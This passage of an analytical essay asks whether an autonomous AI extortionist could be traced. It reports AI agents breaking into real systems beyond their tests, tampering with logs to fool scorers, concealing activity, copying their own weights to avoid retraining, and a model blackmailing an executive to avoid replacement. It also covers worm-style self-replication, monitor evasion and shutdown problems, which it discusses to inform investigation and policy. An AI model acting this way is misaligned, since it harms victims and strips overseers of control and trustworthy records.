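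According to Anthropic's later assessment, its July search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the January break-in in August while collecting material for METR. The company then automatically scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million, or 2%, that the scan flagged. This search found no further cases as serious as the first four. A search that large depends on software to select what people see, and the software can be fooled. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

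OpenAI, by contrast, was slow because its staff had read some of the relevant records but underestimated them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning, and the people on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. OpenAI shut that copy down, fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack that reached Hugging Face began the next day.

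Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders responsible didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time. That is believable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the people watching had an innocent explanation for almost anything they saw.

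Passing the information on took more time. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general email inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agency only later referred the matter to the national cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

These delays count against any simple version of the contact explanation. A record doesn't expose anyone until somebody examines it, even when it is complete, searchable and held by the company best placed to understand it. But an operator can't count on old records staying unread, because their age made no difference once somebody had a reason to look. One disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 100,000 test runs within days, and a second search reached back to January.

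### Were the agents hiding?

As far as anyone has shown, AI agents that attacked real systems have mostly not tried to hide. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents. The agents were trying to complete exercises, and they often wrote that they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its experiments suggested that Mythos 5 would have gone ahead in many cases even with clearer signs that the internet was real, though it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

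OpenAI's agents tampered with records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages in which an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents made these small alterations to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly thought would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's description of successful alterations, unless they mean different copies of the logs. METR did not check OpenAI's report.

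Perfectly forging the agents' own transcripts would not have changed Hugging Face's records or the files in the outside storage account. This somewhat supports the contact explanation, because an attacker may be able to change what it writes about itself but not what other companies have already recorded.

The clearest case of concealment comes from AISI's test. When people publicly questioned its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI isn't certain the agent understood that these were real people, and Willison quotes the same doubt from the institute's technical paper. Either way, it acted much as a human fraudster would. AISI still learned all of this from its own transcripts, which the agent had no way to hide from the people running it.

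The main reason to be careful with these cases is that the laboratories had a full record of every command and usually of the reasoning behind it. The police would have to get such a record from someone else, who might be the criminal. Sysdig's position was closer to that of the police. It captured what JADEPUFFER sent to the machines it attacked, but not the instructions the agent was following. Sysdig could describe the attacker in detail but couldn't name it.

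Any count of known incidents includes only those somebody found, so it depends partly on how hard people have looked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. Anthropic found all four of its incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. A company that never reviewed its transcripts would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than Anthropic. Court files have the same problem, because they leave out the criminals nobody caught.

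The table therefore doesn't show that agents are usually discovered within a few months. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, and without the July review they might never have done so. An extortionist can't stay unnoticed in that way, because the victim has to receive a demand. JADEPUFFER's victim had a ransom note in its database, so it would have known at once that someone had attacked it. But identifying the attacker would have required records from the attacker's side, and no laboratory was going to supply them.

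## Which contacts would an AI extortionist still need, and what could exposure do to it?

Every agent in the 2026 incidents had a person or company behind it, although nobody has identified the one behind JADEPUFFER. Investigators could therefore ask who had started the agent and who stood to gain. If an AI acted for itself, neither question would lead to a person.

### An extortionist with no owner

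"Acting for itself" means that no human gives the AI instructions or collects what it obtains. The AI doesn't have to be conscious or want things the way people do. It might be an escaped laboratory model, or an agent that someone told to earn money and then lost control of. METR described the wider danger in its 2024 rogue replication threat model, which concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

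Nobody has documented an extortionist of this kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Models can do so, however, at least when researchers set up the conditions for it. Air and colleagues cite a controlled test in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% when it had not been trained on the documents. Anyone with a model's weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

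### Which contacts disappear?

| Contact | For an AI acting for itself | Who may hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Food, housing, travel and family | Disappears | Nobody |
| Boasting to friends and rivals | Disappears | Nobody |
| Recruiting and paying affiliates | Can disappear if copies of the AI do the work | Whoever carries the copies' messages to each other |
| Breaking into the victim's network | Remains | The victim and the owners of machines used on the way |
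| Making the demand | Remains | The victim |
| Receiving and spending money | Remains if the AI demands money | Everyone, through the blockchain, and whoever the AI pays |
| Computing power to run the model | New | A cloud company or the owner of a hijacked computer |
| Access to the model's weights | New | The developer or a download site |
| People to do what software can't | New for an operator with no human members | The helpers and the companies they use |

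Most of the names in the court files came from contacts that an AI would not have, such as Stokes's private logins and the dinners allegedly delivered to Jubair's building. An AI gives up nothing by avoiding these contacts, while a human would have to give up much of ordinary life.

But those records mattered because they identified the person behind a crime, and in this case there is no person to find. Investigators would want to know which model the AI was, which machines it was running on and which accounts it used. Unlike food delivery records, a hosting bill might contain that information.

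Computing power is the most important addition. A human extortionist can plan his next move without any company knowing, but an AI can't even plan unless it is running on a computer, and somebody owns that computer and pays for its electricity. Capable models generally need specialised chips called GPUs.

### What if it doesn't want money?

An AI might demand a concession instead of money, for example that a company cancel its plan to shut down a model. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled the plan to replace it. Such a demand needs no wallet, exchange or launderer, so it would leave no payment trail like those investigators followed in the Colonial Pipeline and Bitfinex cases.

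An AI's demand may reveal more about who made it than a ransom note would. Almost anyone can use bitcoin, but very few parties gain from keeping one particular model running, and the executive in Anthropic's experiment had one obvious suspect. If the AI demanded something that thousands of people also wanted, such as the withdrawal of an unpopular policy, it would be much harder to identify from the demand.

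The AI would also have to find out whether the victim had complied. For some demands, it could read a public announcement, which leaves hardly any trace. If it demanded computing power, the victim would know exactly which account was using that power and could cut off the account's access. Demanding concessions instead of money therefore removes the need to cash out, but doesn't always make the AI harder to find.

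### Could it run on stolen computers?

The AI wouldn't need a cloud account if it ran on computers it had broken into. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* with a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. An AI model planned each attack. The model was open-weight, so anyone can download it, and small enough to run on a single GPU.

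The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines they had seeded with common weaknesses. Over 15 seven-day runs, it gained high-level access to an average of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and that machine then did the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. No AI company could have cut the worm off, and removing one machine wouldn't have stopped it.

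Air and colleagues gave agents the narrower task of breaking into a server and setting up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no access to its own weights, installed a different model in 81%, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

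AISI separately tests skills that replication would require, such as buying computing power and passing a know-your-customer check. The best model's success rate on 11 of these tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but models still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Air and colleagues have since shown models completing the installation as part of an unbroken sequence.

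Their targets were easy, however. Each server had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and stored the password the agent needed where the agent could find it. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have a suitable GPU and are easy to break into. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that even a perfect score on AISI's own tests wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

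An AI extortionist that steals computing power has no customer account, and so no payment details or logins tied to one. The remaining evidence is on the hijacked machine and the network around it. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs for running models, and scans of other computers as signs. The largest model they copied took up about 119 gigabytes. If that transfer had lasted a full hour, it would have averaged 264 megabits per second.

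An owner could still miss all this, because companies with GPUs routinely move large models around. But the owner has a reason to look, since somebody else is using an expensive computer. The record is now held by an owner who has the machine but no name, rather than by a company that knows what name its customer gave. That would be a setback for police looking for a human, but if they are looking for an AI, they want the machine.

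Investigators may also be able to trace one hijacked machine to another. In the worm experiment, the weaker devices had to send their queries to a machine with a GPU, and that traffic would show the connection if anyone had logged it. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the model weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own server, so Hugging Face would also have a record.

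Neither experiment shows how long a hidden copy would last. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no ability to cover its tracks, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. The paper also notes that isolating machines, fixing their flaws and cancelling stolen passwords would still stop the worm from spreading.

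Access to the weights is the contact an AI extortionist comes closest to being able to avoid. If the model is open-weight, the original download was one of many, and a copy that already has the weights never needs to download them again. If the model is closed, the AI has to steal its weights or keep using the developer's service, where the developer can monitor it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which Claude did most of the hacking. Anthropic could notice this because Claude was running on its own service. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights, which would also help developers remain able to notice such misuse.

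### Could it spend the ransom without cashing out?

An AI that could buy everything it needed with cryptocurrency would not need to cash out, so it could avoid the step where a human criminal's legal name usually appears.

The tools for this already exist. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI agents and financial services. It found that new ones increasingly let agents make transactions, such as cryptocurrency transfers, instead of only reading data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that every tool worked.

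Spending the coins directly still leaves the payment on the blockchain, but the seller, rather than an exchange, then holds the revealing record. In the Bitfinex case, that record was the home address to which Lichtenstein had gold delivered. A hosting company that accepts bitcoin may not know its customer's name, but it knows which server the customer rented. Anyone who traces a ransom to that company can ask which server it paid for, which could be the one the AI is running on.

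This works only if investigators can trace the payment and the seller cooperates. A privacy coin would make tracing harder. A bulletproof host might refuse to help, though police could still seize its records, as they did with MaxiDed's.

An AI might need to buy very little, which is a more serious problem for the contact explanation. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay from 2024, treats the ability to pay for GPUs as one of the main variables and uses an illustrative price of $1 an hour. Air and colleagues say a GPU that can run their smaller models rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, the median ransom that FinCEN recorded in 2024 would rent one GPU for almost nine years. An AI that wanted only to keep one copy running could collect a single ransom and make very few payments.

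Growth would change that, because a thousand copies would cost between $8.8 million and $17.5 million a year, or roughly 56 to 113 ransoms of that size. Each ransom adds a victim and a payment, and each server adds a supplier, so an AI that spreads creates many more records than one that only keeps itself running.

### Could people do the dealing for it?

An AI could also hire people to open accounts, receive parcels or speak on the phone. These helpers might not know who employed them, just as some of Conti's recruits were never told what their work was for. When Claude published its malicious package during Anthropic's tests, it failed to get a phone number, which a helper could easily have supplied.

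Using a human helper puts the helper's real name on record. The helper also has the messages and payments, and may have a reason to cooperate with the police. Helpers could still protect an AI, as money mules protected the Bayrob gang, because they would know only its chat account and the story it had told them.

Human helpers would also create new risks for the AI. Police who persuade a helper to cooperate can continue the conversation in his name and give the AI false information. They can also pose as a helper from the beginning, just as an investigator posed as a customer of IntelBroker. Anyone who knowingly works for the AI can go to prison, so police regain some of the power they lose when the extortionist itself can't be imprisoned. How much they regain depends on whether the AI can replace the helper.

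### What exposure can do without an arrest

Once investigators identify a human extortionist, they can try to arrest him. With an AI, they would instead have to find and stop its machines, take or freeze its money, close its accounts and, where possible, cut off the model.

Somebody has to have the authority to turn off the machine an AI is running on. *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a question on an online forum, asks what would happen if an escaped AI were running on Amazon's cloud. The writer doubts that Amazon would have a legal right to remove it, since running a rogue AI isn't itself illegal as far as the writer knows. But extortion is illegal, and cloud contracts generally let the company suspend an account used for crime. The writer also raises the harder case of an account holder who cooperates with the AI, though police could then at least investigate that person.

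Nobody needs to know who owns a wallet to seize or freeze its money, as the Colonial Pipeline seizure and Tether's freezes showed. An AI may be more vulnerable to seizure than a human in one respect, because it has to store its keys on some computer, while a person can memorise the words that restore a wallet. Any copy of the AI that is ready to spend the money needs access to those keys, so investigators who seize the computer while that copy is running may get them too.

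American law has had trouble with software that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as programs on a blockchain. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the programs nobody could alter were not anyone's property, so the Treasury couldn't block them under the law it had used. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Coins are easier to deal with, because American prosecutors can bring a civil case against property itself without charging a person.

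Tracing the AI to its developer helps most if the model is closed. The developer can cancel the account or search its logs, and it may recognise the behaviour from its own tests. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. It could still tell investigators how the model tends to behave, but so could anyone with a copy.

Naming the AI would achieve little by itself. Unlike Khoroshev, it wouldn't risk arrest by crossing a border. Exposure would hurt it only if exchanges, hosts and victims acted on investigators' published findings and refused to deal with it.

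### When finding it is not enough

The most obvious difficulty in removing an exposed AI is that it could have many copies. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that a self-supporting AI would need to persist in only one place to spread again. If investigators had a 99% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be about 10% with ten copies and 63% with 100.

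That calculation is probably too favourable to the AI. Copies of the same model, running similar software, tend to share weaknesses, so a method that finds one copy may find nearly all of them. A surviving copy could continue the extortion only if it had the wallet's keys, the stolen data and a way to reach the victim. If investigators had seized the only copies of those, the AI would have to start again with a new victim, who would create new records.

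Spreading these things over many machines would make the operation harder to stop, but would also put the keys on more computers that somebody could seize. Copies that share one wallet have a common point of failure. Separate wallets would avoid that, but would make the copies more like separate extortionists, each of which has to get paid.

Foreign police may know where machines in an uncooperative country are and still be unable to seize them, much as they can't arrest Khoroshev in Russia. Other countries can block the machines' traffic, and exchanges can refuse money linked to them. But an AI with copies elsewhere could abandon the blocked machines, an option that a person in Russia doesn't have.

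Speed may matter more. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. The comparison is a little unfair, since the servers in their experiment had no defences and a company that receives a ransom note knows about the attack at once. But the other copies would be running on hijacked computers, whose owners receive no note and would have to find the copies themselves.

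Stopping the AI may also come too late for the victim. If it has already published the stolen data or destroyed the only decryption key, no seizure will undo that.

RAND, an American policy institute, has rehearsed a much larger version of this problem. In its *Infinite Potential* exercise, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. RAND ran the scenario four times, and attribution emerged as a key need because it shaped how countries could respond to each other. The organisers wrote the week's delay into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. The exercise does show that a government might blame another country before the AI is exposed, a risk that ordinary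 ransomware rarely carries.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports on another RAND study, which considered three last resorts against a rogue AI: disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems to fight it. The study found none of them reliable. All three would also be far out of proportion to the extortion of one company, so in an ordinary case investigators depend on finding the machines and money early.

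### Identity checks for cloud customers

If an AI needs computing power, governments could require the companies that rent it out to check their customers' identities, as banks already must. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* says that American cloud companies had no such duty. That fits the government's reasons for proposing one, although VOVE ID sells identity checks and would profit from the change.

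In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, arguing that this would help stop foreign hackers from using American infrastructure. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the rule concerns foreign customers. But a company can't know which customers are foreign without asking, so Americans would presumably have to answer some questions too.

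*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. There is no public sign that it had become binding by October 2026. The rule drew on a 2021 presidential order on malicious hacking and a 2023 order on AI, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. For now, what an American cloud company asks its customers depends largely on its own policy and on how they pay.

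The case for such a rule is that it would attach a checked identity to something every AI needs. Including resellers matters because MaxiDed's customers reached legitimate hosting companies through them. An AI has no genuine identity document, so it would have to pass the check by deception or persuade a person to pass it. Either way, there would be an account that the company could later close and compare with others.

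Cloud companies would bear much of the burden. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm briefing by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, calls the proposal potentially burdensome and its definition of cloud services "expansive". The definition would include proxy services, which relay traffic much as the VPN did in the Stokes case, as well as services that deliver web pages or look up site addresses. Companies object to covering so many services, but investigators might welcome it because more providers would have to identify their customers. Customers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, would also have to trust more companies with their identities.

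The checks wouldn't always work, either, because a middleman such as Suex or a money mule can pass them on someone else's behalf. An AI might also learn to pass them itself, which is why AISI includes passing a KYC check among its replication tests. Rules for cloud companies also don't cover hijacked servers or home computers, and Air and colleagues point out that their smaller models are small enough to run on consumer GPUs.

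An identity check would probably be most effective against an AI that needed many powerful machines for a long time, because hijacking enough of them would be difficult and renting them would require many accounts. It would be least effective against a single small copy.

### Identification for AI agents

Another proposal is to identify the agents themselves. In the version that has made the most progress, the company running an agent publishes a cryptographic key and signs the agent's requests to websites with the matching private key. A website can then check that a request came from that company's agent. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and engineers have been working on a standard called Web Bot Auth. These schemes remain largely voluntary.

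A signature confirms which company a cooperative agent belongs to, but it can't help identify an agent that doesn't sign its requests. A rogue AI would send unsigned requests, as most human users do. If websites began to refuse those, it would need to steal a signing key or pass as a person.

Identification could still have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where it took nine days to establish whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI's network had automatically attached a verifiable identifier to everything the agents sent out, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on the first day. The network, not the agent, would have to attach the identifier, because an agent that can get around its restrictions may also be able to leave it out.

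That would make identification most useful for accidents at companies that want their agents to be recognisable. An extortionist with no owner has no such company behind it. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, investigators could rule those agents out more quickly, but they would still have to trace an extortionist without one through its victim, its machines and its money.
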